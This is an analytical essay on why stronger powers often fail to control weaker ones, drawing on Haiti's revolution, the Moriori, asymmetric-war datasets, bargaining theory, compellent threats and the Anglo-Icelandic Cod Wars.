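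In 1789, Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, had about half a million enslaved people, roughly 30,000 white colonists and nearly as many free people of colour, some of whom owned slaves themselves. The ratio was similar to Jamaica's, so numbers alone cannot explain why the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue succeeded.

After the French Revolution began, however, white planters quarrelled with royal officials and with each other, and free people of colour took up arms for equal rights. In August 1791 enslaved people on the northern plain rose together and burned hundreds of plantations. Many of the organisers were drivers and coachmen, whose work let them travel and meet. When France went to war with Britain and Spain in 1793, Spain, which held the neighbouring colony, armed the rebels, and British troops invaded. The French commissioners, desperate for soldiers, proclaimed emancipation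 in the colony that year, and the government in Paris extended it to all French colonies in February 1794. Toussaint Louverture, the ablest rebel commander, then left the Spanish side for the French.

By 1801 Toussaint governed the whole island. Napoleon sent an army the next year to take it back, and at first the army succeeded. Toussaint submitted, and the French arrested him and shipped him to France, where he died in prison. But yellow fever was killing thousands of French soldiers, and news arrived that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. Black and mixed-race officers serving with the French changed sides. War with Britain resumed in 1803, and the Royal Navy cut off reinforcements. The French surrendered in November, and Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

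### Four conditions for near-complete control

Control in these cases was most complete when:

- the stronger side could get what it wanted without the weaker side's consent;
- the weaker side had no outside ally and nowhere to flee;
- its members could not act together;
- holding them cost little compared with what the stronger side gained.

None of the four conditions fits every case neatly. Cases chosen for their outcome also cannot prove that these conditions produce control, since the same conditions may exist where control failed. Saint-Domingue is the most useful evidence because several of the conditions changed there within a few years and control collapsed.

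The invaders of the Chathams mainly wanted land, which they could take without Moriori consent. Labour was harder to get, and RNZ reports that many Moriori refused to work despite beatings and executions. Planters needed labour above all. They gained some cooperation by offering garden plots and better jobs, but they never needed anyone to consent to slavery. In Mexico, Spain needed consent much less from the defeated Aztecs than from the Tlaxcaltecs, who got better terms. Cortés could not have taken the Aztec capital without them.

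Escape from the Chathams was nearly impossible, though RNZ describes one man, Koche, who tried to poison his master and escaped on a whaling ship. Outside contact had mostly helped the invaders. Brett (2015), in *'The miserable remnant of this ill-used people'*, argues that contact with Britain and Australia gave them both their weapons and their racial ideas. Britain was also a potential protector of the Moriori. The British Resident in New Zealand warned in 1836 that the expedition would probably end in their extermination or enslavement, and Britain annexed the islands in 1842. But it sent no official until 1855, and a magistrate proclaimed the end of slavery only in 1863. The Waitangi Tribunal found that the Crown could feasibly have intervened and that many lives were lost because it did not.

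In the Americas, places to hide helped weaker groups resist conquest. Hennessy, a historian of the Caribbean, notes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly while nomadic and forest peoples stayed unconquered for centuries. In Jamaica, communities of escaped slaves called Maroons fought from the mountains until Britain recognised their freedom by treaty in 1739. In return, they agreed to hand over new runaways, which made escape harder for others, and they later helped defeat a slave uprising known as Tacky's Revolt. Tlaxcala had an outside ally, Spain, and beat the Aztecs with its help, but then came under Spanish rule.

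The Moriori case most directly contradicts the condition that the weaker side is unable to act together. A thousand people met, debated and carried out a common decision not to fight, and the invaders broke up their communities only afterwards. For the period before enslavement, the condition would have to be that the weaker side *does not* resist together, whatever the reason. Slaveholders worked hard to prevent joint action, and the Aztecs' subjects and rivals had long failed to unite against Tenochtitlan before the Spaniards gave them an opportunity.

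The 900 Māori settlers lived among the Moriori, so they had no separate garrison to pay for. Most of them left when whaling declined and land in Taranaki came into dispute. In 1870 Moriori outnumbered the Māori still living there, but a court nevertheless awarded Māori more than 97 per cent of the main island on the ground of conquest. From then on the colonial state upheld the conquerors' title for them. Slavery in the sugar colonies was expensive to maintain, but revenue from sugar paid for the soldiers. That revenue no longer covered the expense in Saint-Domingue, where France lost most of the army it sent in 1802 and 1803. In 1825 France tried a less expensive method, sending a squadron of warships to Port-au-Prince to demand 150 million francs in compensation for the former colonists, and Haiti's government agreed to pay.

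## How often does the stronger side win a war?

Wars are a convenient test of the claim because most have a known winner, and governments usually had some idea of how many soldiers they had before the fighting began. Since 1800 the much stronger side has won about seven wars in ten. But that share has fallen over time, to slightly less than half in the second half of the twentieth century.

### Two centuries of unequal wars

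These figures come from the American political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft. In his paper *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), he selected the wars in the Correlates of War, a standard database, in which one side was far stronger than the other. He later extended the count to 2003 in a book of the same name.

He measures a side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He then halves the stronger side's figure, because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere and cannot put everything into one war. A war qualifies if the halved figure is still at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965, for example, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 soldiers:

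(194 × 2.5) ÷ 2 = 242.5, against 19 × 0.256 = 4.9

That is a ratio of roughly 50 to 1, and Arreguín-Toft gets 53 to 1 when he adds the allies who sent combat troops.

Multiplying population by the number of soldiers makes gaps between states look larger than they are. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy would score about ten times higher, just enough to qualify for the list. Some of the listed wars are therefore less lopsided than they sound.

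The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of the 200 wars in the book. For each half-century, the table gives the stronger side's success rate and the share of wars in which the two sides used different kinds of strategy. The strategy figures come from the 2001 article.

| Period | Wars | Strong side won | Strategies differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
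| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars, such as the Korean War, as losses for the strong side, so his count does not show that weak sides won most of the wars after 1950. The rule is reasonable for testing the claim, since a strong state that fights to a draw has not gained control of its enemy. But a weaker side that only avoided defeat may not have got what it wanted either.

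The kinds of war on the list also changed. Many of the nineteenth-century wars were colonial conquests, and many of the later ones were fights for independence. Arreguín-Toft accepts that colonial wars may be a special case, but answers that if power decides wars, it should decide those too.

### When the two sides fight differently

Arreguín-Toft thinks the interaction of the two sides' strategies matters more than their relative strength. A *direct* strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces to destroy its capacity to fight, while an *indirect* strategy attacks its will to continue. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, in which small groups raid the enemy and avoid pitched battles. The strong side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly against civilians. He counts bombing cities as barbarism when commanders have good reason to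 think it has no military value.

His theory predicts these results:

| | Weak side defends directly | Weak side uses guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong side attacks directly** | Strong side wins quickly | Weak side wins a long war |
| **Strong side uses barbarism** | Weak side wins a long war | Strong side wins |

When two regular armies meet head on, the larger one keeps its full advantage. Guerrillas reduce that advantage by avoiding places where the larger army can destroy them. Bombing a country whose army fights conventionally tends to stiffen resistance, as German bombing did in Britain. But barbarism can defeat guerrillas, because they need places to hide and depend on civilians for food, information and recruits. In the Murid War of 1830 to 1859, Russian columns made no progress against mountain fighters who disappeared into the Chechen forests. The Russians eventually cut down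 so much of the forest that they could bring up heavy artillery, and resistance soon collapsed.

In this theory, delay hurts the strong side because its leaders and public expect to beat a small enemy quickly. When they don't, the leaders must either escalate, which costs more, or look incompetent. Either way, people at home start asking why the war is still going on.

The results fit the theory fairly well. Arreguín-Toft found that strong sides won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach. When the approaches differed, weak sides won 63 per cent. Wars with different approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for the others. Outside help for the weak side does not seem to explain the pattern, since even weak sides without it were about three times as likely to succeed when the approaches differed.

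However, the 63 per cent is based on only 22 wars, those on Arreguín-Toft's list in which the approaches differed. The weak side won 14 of them. The list classifies Algeria's war of independence against France and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as wars with matching approaches, so according to his theory France and the Soviet Union should have won. The list classifies Vietnam the same way, but a note in the article says the approaches there differed.

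The theory also cannot explain most of the strong side's decline. Wars in which the two sides used different approaches rose from 5.9 to 22.2 per cent of the total. If strong sides had won 76 per cent of the matching wars and 37 per cent of the others in every period, that rise would have lowered their overall success rate from about 74 to about 67 per cent. It actually fell from 88 to 49 per cent. Even when the approaches matched, strong sides on Arreguín-Toft's list won more than nine in ten wars before 1850 but only about six in ten after 1950.

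### Who has more at stake?

Andrew Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, had already proposed another explanation, which is that the weaker side usually has more to lose. His argument runs as follows:

1. The strong side can invade and occupy the weak side's country, but the weak side cannot do the same in return.
2. The war is therefore a matter of survival for the weak side and only one concern among many for the strong side.
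3. As the war goes on, its costs compete with other things that people in the strong country want, and opposition grows.
4. Eventually the strong side's government can no longer keep the war going politically, although its army is undefeated.

The weak side doesn't have to win battles, but it must keep fighting and inflicting losses. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's 1969 remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose".

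France held Indochina, which included Vietnam, for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000. After the Vietnamese began a guerrilla war in 1946, nearly 200,000 troops were not enough to hold it. The defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3 per cent of French forces in Indochina, but it left the French government unable to send more.

The American war in Vietnam is Mack's main example. The United States wanted to preserve a non-communist South Vietnam against North Vietnam and the Vietcong, the communist guerrillas in the South. It sent combat troops in 1965 and had about half a million there by 1968, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the American population. Early that year the communists launched the Tet offensive, a wave of attacks across the South. They suffered heavy losses, but the offensive's scale shocked Americans who had heard that victory was near.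 President Johnson decided not to run again, and for the first time Washington turned down a military request for more troops. The Americans withdrew in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later.

One of Arreguín-Toft's three objections to Mack's account is that a state's strength is a poor predictor of how much it cares about a war. Great powers often convince themselves that a distant conflict is vital. Britain fought the Boers, the Dutch-descended settlers of southern Africa, partly because it thought it needed the Cape to protect the sea route to India, and with it the empire. American leaders came to think their country's credibility depended on South Vietnam. In Arreguín-Toft's view, they limited the war mainly because they feared China would intervene, not because they thought little was at stake.

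He also objects that Mack cannot explain why some unequal wars end quickly while others drag on. Mack's partial answer is that the colonial wars of the nineteenth century ended before opposition had time to grow, but this doesn't explain why they were so short.

The last objection concerns the trend. If a large gap in strength produces a large gap in resolve, wars with similar gaps in strength should turn out much the same in every period, and they have not. This seems the most damaging of the three objections, at least to the idea that resolve follows from strength. Stakes could still matter if something other than the gap in strength, such as nationalism, raised them for weak sides in the twentieth century.

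Vietnam does not settle the dispute between Mack and Arreguín-Toft. Arreguín-Toft divides the war into four overlapping contests. American bombing failed to make the North give up, but American troops usually won pitched battles against regular units. Their sweeps against guerrillas failed, largely because artillery and air strikes killed civilians and turned villagers against the Americans. The Phoenix programme, which targeted Vietcong leaders, did serious damage. Arreguín-Toft concludes that by 1969 the United States had beaten the North militarily, yet the war lasted another four years and the American public lost patience. Mack would say much the same about how the war ended, but Arreguín-Toft thinks political weakness at home matters only when victory takes longer than people expected, and that mismatched strategies cause the delay. Mack's account would be circular if the only evidence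 of North Vietnam's determination were that it won.

Mack also considers whether only democracies have this problem, since dictators can suppress protest and hide casualties. He doubts it and cites Portugal, whose dictatorship was still fighting to keep its African colonies when he wrote most of the article. He noticed that the Portuguese elite was divided over whether the wars were worth it. In April 1974 Portuguese officers overthrew the regime, and the colonies were independent by the end of the following year.

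### Guerrillas before and after the First World War

If guerrilla warfare alone explained the decline of the strong, guerrillas should have done well in the nineteenth century too. They did not. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, assembled 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, all of which involved guerrilla warfare and at least 1,000 battle deaths. States defeated the insurgents this often:

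| | Before the First World War | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers | 81% | 40% |
| Other states | 80% | 33% |

Lyall and Wilson, like Arreguín-Toft, do not count a state as the winner if it had to make concessions. States' win rate may have fallen even more steeply than their count shows, since they think they have missed some nineteenth-century revolts that states wiped out.

Great powers had far more soldiers and money than other states, but in these figures they did hardly any better against insurgents. They may have fought harder wars, often far from home and as foreign occupiers.

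Lyall and Wilson criticise Arreguín-Toft for putting several kinds of conflict into one list, since different things may decide a guerrilla war and a war between regular armies. They attribute the change to mechanization. Nineteenth-century armies got much of their food from local people, often by force, and learned a great deal about them in the process. Later armies brought their own supplies and travelled in vehicles, so they knew less about who was an insurgent. They often punished the wrong people, which created more insurgents.

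To test this, Lyall and Wilson measured each army's mechanization by its number of soldiers per military vehicle a year before the war. From 1918 on, the expected chance of victory was 50 per cent lower for the most mechanized quarter of armies than for the least mechanized quarter, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 89 per cent. Foreign occupation is associated with a 59 per cent lower chance of victory, and substantial outside support for the insurgents with an 87 per cent lower chance. These are correlations, and mechanized armies differ from others in many ways that statistical controls cannot fully account for.

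Lyall and Wilson found that before 1918, states with a larger share of the world's military and economic resources were more likely to defeat insurgents. After 1918 they found no clear relationship. They suggest that the link between power and victory disappeared, but that may be too strong, because in one of their models for the years since 1945, which measures mechanization by the use of helicopters, more powerful states were again more likely to win. Power probably still helped after 1918, but much less than in the nineteenth century.

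### Is the measure of strength at fault?

Some of the stronger side's recorded defeats may be cases where the wrong side was classed as stronger. Arreguín-Toft's list counts China as the stronger side in the Second Opium War of 1856 to 1860, which it lost to Britain and France, and in the war it lost to Japan in 1895. China had an enormous population and a large army, so it scores high when strength is measured by multiplying the two. But few people at the time who had seen a British steam gunboat would have considered China stronger than Britain. The list also counts the Arab states that lost the Six-Day War to Israel in 1967 as the stronger side.

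In *The Power of Nations*, Michael Beckley (2018) thinks most measures of national power have this problem. Population and gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, don't account for what a state must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. Beckley proposes measuring *net* resources, which are what remains after those costs. Since few countries publish figures for this, he uses a rough substitute, GDP multiplied by GDP per person.

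Suppose two countries each have a GDP of $1 trillion, but one has 500 million people and the other 50 million. By Beckley's measure, the smaller country is ten times as strong, because its GDP per person is $20,000 and the other's is $2,000. He reports that net measures like this one predict the results of great-power wars and disputes over the past two centuries better than gross measures like GDP. This would help explain how Britain and Japan beat China.

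A net measure of power does not explain the American failure in Vietnam. The United States was much richer per person than North Vietnam, so a net measure makes its advantage even larger and its failure more surprising. The same is true of France in Algeria. A better measure can remove some false exceptions to the claim, but it confirms others.

Most research uses a different measure, the capability ratio. A state's share of world capabilities is the average of its shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. The ratio is one side's share divided by the two sides' combined share. If one state has 12 per cent and its opponent has 3 per cent, the first state's ratio is 12 ÷ 15, or 0.8.

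Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well this ratio predicts the results of militarized disputes, in which states threaten or use force but mostly stop short of war. They found it "barely better than random guessing". A new score they built from the same data using machine learning predicted results about ten times better.

The improvement matters because the new score uses no extra information. The components of strength do help predict who gets their way, but a simple ratio loses most of their predictive value. A state's soldiers may matter more in one century than in another, and a large steel industry may be of little use against certain opponents. A score that an algorithm has fitted to past results could merely describe them, so it should be tested by how well it predicts disputes the algorithm has not seen.

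Measures of strength also predict outcomes poorly partly because most militarized disputes end in stalemate. Predicting stalemate every time is therefore right most of the time, and that is hard to improve on even with a very good measure of strength.

### Disputes that never become wars

Counting wars leaves out every case in which the weaker side gave in without fighting. Suppose the weak state submits in 80 of 100 disputes between strong and weak states. The other 20 become wars, and the strong side wins half of those.

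| | Disputes | Strong side prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Weak side submits without war | 80 | 80 |
| War | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

The stronger side wins 50 per cent of wars but prevails in 90 per cent of disputes, so a historian who looked only at wars would underestimate how often it prevails.

Wars are probably a biased sample of this kind. A government that expects certain defeat can usually save lives and property by conceding early. It is more likely to fight if it thinks it has a chance, so wars should be most common where the result is hard to predict. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and bases and territory from Finland. The three Baltic states agreed, and the Soviet Union annexed them the next year. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union won the Winter War that followed. Arreguín-Toft's list includes the Winter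 War but none of the other three disputes.

Selection can also make the strong look more successful than they are. Strong states don't make every demand they would like to, and they are most likely to drop the ones that would be hard to enforce. Suppose that, besides the 100 disputes in the example, there are 40 cases in which the strong side wanted something but decided that the weak side would resist too fiercely. With these included, the strong side gets its way in 90 cases out of 140, or 64 per cent. Such cases are even harder to count than quiet submissions, because a government that drops a demand may never mention it. In these cases, the weak state benefits from its ability to resist without having to use it.

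Nobody has a complete list of demands, both made and unmade, so how often the strong control the weak is unknown. The success rate in wars is not an estimate of that figure and could be well above or below it.

The same problem affects the trend, since strong sides might win a smaller share of wars simply because weak states have become better at avoiding hopeless ones. If that were the whole explanation, the strong would have as much control as ever and need fewer wars to keep it. The end of the European empires makes this hard to believe. Britain and France gave up most of their African colonies without a war, although they were still far stronger than the people they had ruled. Those cases are also missing from the list of wars.

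### What the winner gets

Winning a war does not guarantee control of the loser. In 1957 French paratroopers broke the Algerian independence movement's network in the city of Algiers. They used torture widely, and the movement never regained the military initiative. But Mack notes that news of their methods helped to turn people in France against the war, and Algeria became independent in 1962. Arreguín-Toft concludes that barbarism can win a war but always backfires if the aim is long-term political control. Algeria is a clear example, though "always" seems too strong given how long some conquerors have ruled by terror.

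The winner recorded in a list of wars can depend on when the compiler treats each war as over. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001, which would have looked like an easy victory for the stronger side. In August 2021 the Taliban retook Kabul. Arreguín-Toft left that war and the Iraq war of 2003 out of his figures for each half-century because the new half-century was less than five years old. But his overall total seems to count both as victories for the stronger side, since it has two more wars and two more such victories than the four half-centuries combined.

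He lists Britain's war against the Boers as a victory for the stronger side, and in 1902 the Boer republics did surrender and become British colonies. But by 1910 they were part of a self-governing Union of South Africa, whose first prime minister, Louis Botha, had been a Boer general. Britain had lost most of its say over how South Africa was run, though it kept the naval base at the Cape, and Botha took the country into the First World War on the British side.

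## How does a weaker party get its way against a stronger one?

Britain could have kept ruling the defeated Boers by force, but that would have been expensive, and it wanted South Africa's loyalty. The Boers therefore still had *leverage*, which is anything a party can withhold or inflict, and so use to bargain for concessions.

### What each side is left with if talks fail

Bargaining theory starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash argued that two rational parties should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over that point. If they are dividing money and care only about how much they get, each takes its disagreement payoff plus half of what the deal adds.

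Suppose two sides can divide 100 if they agree:

| Who can hurt whom | If talks fail, strong side gets | If talks fail, weak side gets | Gain from agreeing | Strong side's share | Weak side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Strong can hurt weak | 0 | −40 | 140 | 70 | 30 |
| Each can hurt the other | −60 | −40 | 200 | 40 | 60 |

In the second row, agreement leaves the two sides 140 better off than failure would, so each gains 70, which takes the weak side from −40 to 30. In the last row, the weak side gets the larger share because it can do more damage in this particular dispute, no matter how many more soldiers the other side has. Iran's position beside the Strait of Hormuz gives it this kind of advantage.

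The table assumes that both sides would carry out their threats. A side that does damage usually loses something too. If the weak side would lose another 30 by hurting the strong one, its disagreement payoff falls to −70 and its share to 45, which is still more than the 30 it would get if it had no way to hit back.

A weaker party can also get the better deal by being more patient. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and each refusal delays the deal and makes it worth less to both. Suppose a deal is worth 100, and each round of delay reduces its value by 20 per cent for the strong side but only 5 per cent for the weak side. If the strong side makes the first offer, it will keep about 21 and offer 79. The weak side would refuse anything less, because it could get 83 by making the next offer, and 83 a round later is worth 79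 to it now. If the two rates were swapped, the strong side would keep 83.

A rich state can usually wait longer than a poor one, so delay often helps the stronger side. But Mack's argument about unequal stakes in small wars suggests that it doesn't always.

In 1962, the American sociologist Richard Emerson expressed the general idea as a rule that A's power over B equals B's *dependence* on A. B depends on A when B needs something A supplies and can't easily get it elsewhere. The rule is a definition, but it implies ways for a weak party to improve its position. The weak party can learn to do without what the strong party supplies or find another supplier. It can also make its own goods more desirable to the strong party, or join with rival suppliers so that the strong party can't get those goods elsewhere.

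### Gaining by being unable to give way

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, noticed that a bargainer can gain by losing the freedom to make concessions. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to persuade the seller that he can't pay more than $16,000. Just saying so wouldn't prove it, but the buyer could make an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he can't go higher. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than keep the house has to accept.

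A weak state can also resist pressure by making commitments to its own voters. If a prime minister has promised not to give up any territory and would lose office for breaking that promise, a foreign government can't expect to get territory by pressing harder.

Committing itself to a demand helps a weaker party only if the other side learns of the commitment before making its own and believes it would be hard to undo. The terms also have to leave the other side better off than no deal would. If both sides commit to incompatible demands, they get nothing. A government also has a strong reason to exaggerate how much its voters constrain it, so a foreign government will look for evidence that would be hard to stage, such as a small majority in parliament or a promise that predates the dispute.

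### Goliath's curse

Strong states have trouble with a different kind of commitment, the promise to stop once a demand is met. Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. A threat therefore needs a promise to go with it, and a very strong state finds that promise hard to make believable because little prevents it from making a second demand. Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, developed this idea in his doctoral research. The Belfer Center's *Commitment Problems and Compellent Threats* summarises his early argument that weak states may resist even moderate demands in the hope of avoiding later ones.

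Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a state that gives in to a stronger one may acquire a reputation for giving in, which will hurt it in later disputes. The stronger state could compensate it by demanding less or offering something in return, and then even a weaker state that worried about its reputation would agree. But Sechser argues that military strength makes a state more likely to underestimate this harm, so it offers too little and the weaker state refuses.

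In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser later gave another reason why powerful states' threats might fail. In his model, a strong state demands part of something a weaker state owns. If the weaker state refuses, they fight a war in which the winner takes everything and both sides suffer losses from the fighting. The strong state doesn't know whether its target is tough, and would suffer small losses, or reluctant, and would suffer large ones. The table applies his formulas to invented numbers for a disputed item worth 100.

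| | Moderately strong state | Much stronger state |
|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning a war | 50% | 70% |
| Its own cost of war | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of war to a tough target | 5 | 10 |
| Cost of war to a reluctant target | 10 | 20 |
| Largest demand that either target accepts | 55 | 80 |
| Largest demand that a reluctant target accepts | 60 | 90 |
| The larger demand pays if the chance of a tough target is below | 25% | 40% |

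In the first column, a tough target expects to keep 50 on average by fighting, less its costs of 5, so it will give up as much as 55 to avoid a war. A demand for 60 would get more from a reluctant target, but a tough one would fight. The much stronger state can risk the higher demand more often, because its war costs are lower and a reluctant target has more to give. If the chance of meeting a tough target is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the moderately strong state's threats fail about 3 per cent of the time and the much stronger state's about 8 per cent, though the much stronger state still does far better overall.

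The prospect of another dispute makes even reluctant targets harder to coerce. A reluctant target that fights now can pass for a tough one and face a smaller demand next time. If a future dispute is worth half as much as the present one, after allowing for the chance that it never happens, the reluctant target in the second column will give up at most 85 instead of 90. A strong state that could credibly promise to stop after one demand would therefore get more the first time.

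Finland was the weaker party in 1939, when Soviet negotiators pressed it for bases and territory, repeatedly pointing to islands on a map and asking whether it would give them up. Stalin had chances to accept Finnish counteroffers, but he thought the Finns would not dare to fight. Finland refused his demands, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war that followed. Finland ceded more land than Stalin had first demanded, but it stayed independent, unlike the Baltic states that had given in.

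### How often do threats work?

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded, under threat of force, that another change something. Scholars call this *compellence*, as opposed to deterrence, which aims to prevent an action. The target complied fully in 87 cases, or 41.4 per cent.

| State making the threat | Threats | Full compliance |
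|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

In these figures, stronger states were less likely to get what they demanded. Sechser warns that the figures are two-way comparisons that don't account for other differences between the cases. Strong states may have demanded more, as his model predicts. *Coercion, Survival, and War* stresses that some demands are so severe that meeting them would endanger the target, and no threat short of destruction is likely to make a government accept them.

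Selection distorts counts of threats as well as counts of wars. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) showed how the most credible deterrent threats can fail more often than others among the cases that historians observe. A challenger who expects a serious response usually stays quiet, so those who go ahead tend to be unusually determined. Similarly, great powers may end up making explicit demands mainly of stubborn states. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) makes a related objection to the debate over nuclear weapons. It separates threats that grow out of a crisis, which the target could have avoided by backing down early, from threats that take the target by surprise. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024), put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent.

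A weak state may also refuse because it doubts that the strong one will act. Allen and Fordham (2011) set out to test this explanation, among others, in *From Melos to Baghdad*. Sechser's data give it some support. Half the threats that came with troop movements or other shows of force succeeded, compared with one in eight of the rest.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, accept that fear of further demands leads weak states to resist, but they disagree with Sechser about why. Sechser argues that targets fight to earn a reputation that will deter the next demand. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro think a target may expect the next demand whatever it does, in which case it gains nothing by giving in to this one.

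A 2018 survey experiment tested the role of promises on 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some were told that China was the stronger power in the region, others that the United States was. When China was stronger, respondents found its threat more believable and its promise of peace less believable, as the theory predicts. The effect on the threat was about twice as large, so on balance they were *less* willing to resist. Respondents were also about 13 per cent less willing to resist if China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam. Citizens of a superpower answering a survey are a poor stand-in for the government of a small state, but the experiment varied strength while keeping the demand the same, which Sechser's historical comparison could not do.

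A stronger state is probably more likely to get compliance with the same demand. Powerful states fail often because they ask for a lot and can't easily convince their targets that they won't demand more. A powerful state can also use force to get what it wants after a threat fails. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1991, and the American-led coalition drove its army out in six weeks of fighting. Sechser counts that threat as a failure, although the United States got what it had demanded.

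Early resistance is not always wise. Treisman (2004) argues that appeasement often seems to work better than fighting to show resolve. He thinks that selective concessions slowed the break-up of the British Empire, and that Habsburg Spain hastened its decline by defending its reputation whatever the consequences.

### The Cod Wars

The disputes between Britain and Iceland over fishing rights, in which only one person died, are probably the best-known modern case of a tiny state beating a great power. In the 1970s Britain had about 250 times as many people as Iceland, which had no army or navy, only a coast guard with a few small ships. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cod Wars and Lessons for Maritime Counterinsurgency* describes Britain's navy as the second most powerful in the world.

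In 1952, Iceland extended its fishing limits from three nautical miles to four. Britain, Iceland's largest market for fish, closed its ports to Icelandic catches. By Emerson's rule, this should have hurt Iceland badly, but according to Atlas Obscura's *How Iceland Beat the British in the Four Cod Wars*, the Soviet Union found buyers for the fish. The United States then did the same, perhaps because it feared Soviet influence. Britain gave up in 1956, and Iceland later extended its limits three more times.

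| Dispute | Limit Iceland claimed | What Britain got in the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–61 | 12 miles | Three years' restricted fishing in parts of the outer zone, and a promise to take future disputes to the International Court of Justice |
| 1972–73 | 50 miles | About 130,000 tonnes of fish a year for two years, in restricted areas |
| 1975–76 | 200 miles | Access for about 24 trawlers at a time, for six months |

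Britain sent warships each time to protect its trawlers. Icelandic patrol boats harassed the trawlers, and in the 1970s they towed cutters that severed the wires of the trawlers' nets. The frigates could easily have sunk the patrol boats, but Britain was not going to kill an ally's coastguards over cod. Without shooting, the navy could do little except get in the way, and ships from the two sides kept colliding.

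Iceland's leverage came mostly from the American-run air base at Keflavík, which NATO used to track Soviet submarines entering the Atlantic. Vasquez and Owsiak recount that during the dispute over the 50-mile limit, Iceland threatened to leave the alliance and evict the American forces. In the last dispute, it threatened to leave again and temporarily broke off diplomatic relations with Britain. CIMSEC's *The Cod Wars and Today* notes that no other member or combination of members could have replaced what Iceland gave NATO. Britain's allies therefore had a strong interest in a settlement and pressed Britain to make one.

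Leaving NATO would have been a serious step for Iceland, which had no army, but domestic politics helped make the threat believable. Before the confrontation at sea began, the coalition that took office in Reykjavík in 1971 had promised both to extend the fishing limits and to review the American presence. Fish made up most of the country's exports, and voters cared intensely about them. Good Authority, a political science site, describes Icelandic politicians as clearly constrained by public pressure. This closely matches Schelling's argument, although nobody had planned the constraint as a tactic.

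Steinsson's *Why Did the Cod Wars Occur and Why Did Iceland Win Them?* compares four explanations. According to liberal theory, democracy, trade and shared institutions should keep the peace. Britain and Iceland had all three and still confronted each other repeatedly, though those ties may help explain why nobody opened fire in earnest. According to structural realism, states put their security first, which fits Britain's concessions better than Iceland's willingness to risk the alliance that protected it. In a third theory, conflict comes from poor information, promises that nobody can enforce, or goods that the parties can't divide. The last cause hardly applies here, because fish are easy to divide. Steinsson prefers neoclassical realism, in which leaders pursue security but domestic politics limits them. Leaders on both sides had security reasons to settle, but the British leaders were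 freer to act on them, so Britain conceded more.

This seems right, but Keflavík can't be the whole explanation. *Troubled Waters*, a history of Britain's fishery disputes from 1948 to 1964, finds that Norway, the Soviet Union and Denmark also extended their limits in those years, and that Britain had to admit defeat every time. Governments around the world were claiming wider zones, and Britain itself adopted a 200-mile fishing limit in 1977. Iceland would probably have got its 200 miles eventually, but its leverage got them sooner, despite a 1974 International Court of Justice ruling that Iceland could not unilaterally exclude British boats from the 50-mile zone.

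Even so, the Cod Wars show that the more powerful do not always control the weaker. Britain was stronger than Iceland by any reasonable measure and still failed to get what it wanted.

### Small allies and their patrons

Other small allies besides Iceland have found that they could use a patron's needs to their advantage. In *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), the American political scientist Robert Keohane argued that the United States had given its weaker partners influence by attaching so much importance to its alliances. If American leaders say that their country's security or credibility depends on a small ally, that ally's government knows that a threat to abandon it is probably empty, because a breakdown would do the United States too much harm.

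Keohane described three ways small allies influence the United States. They can bargain openly with the American government. They can also work through separate parts of that government, since an agency that wants something from them has a reason to argue their case against other agencies. And they can appeal to American interest groups and public opinion. The last two help a small ally because a great power seldom acts as a unit. A navy that needs an ally's harbour may care much more about keeping it than the foreign ministry cares about the policy the ally wants changed.

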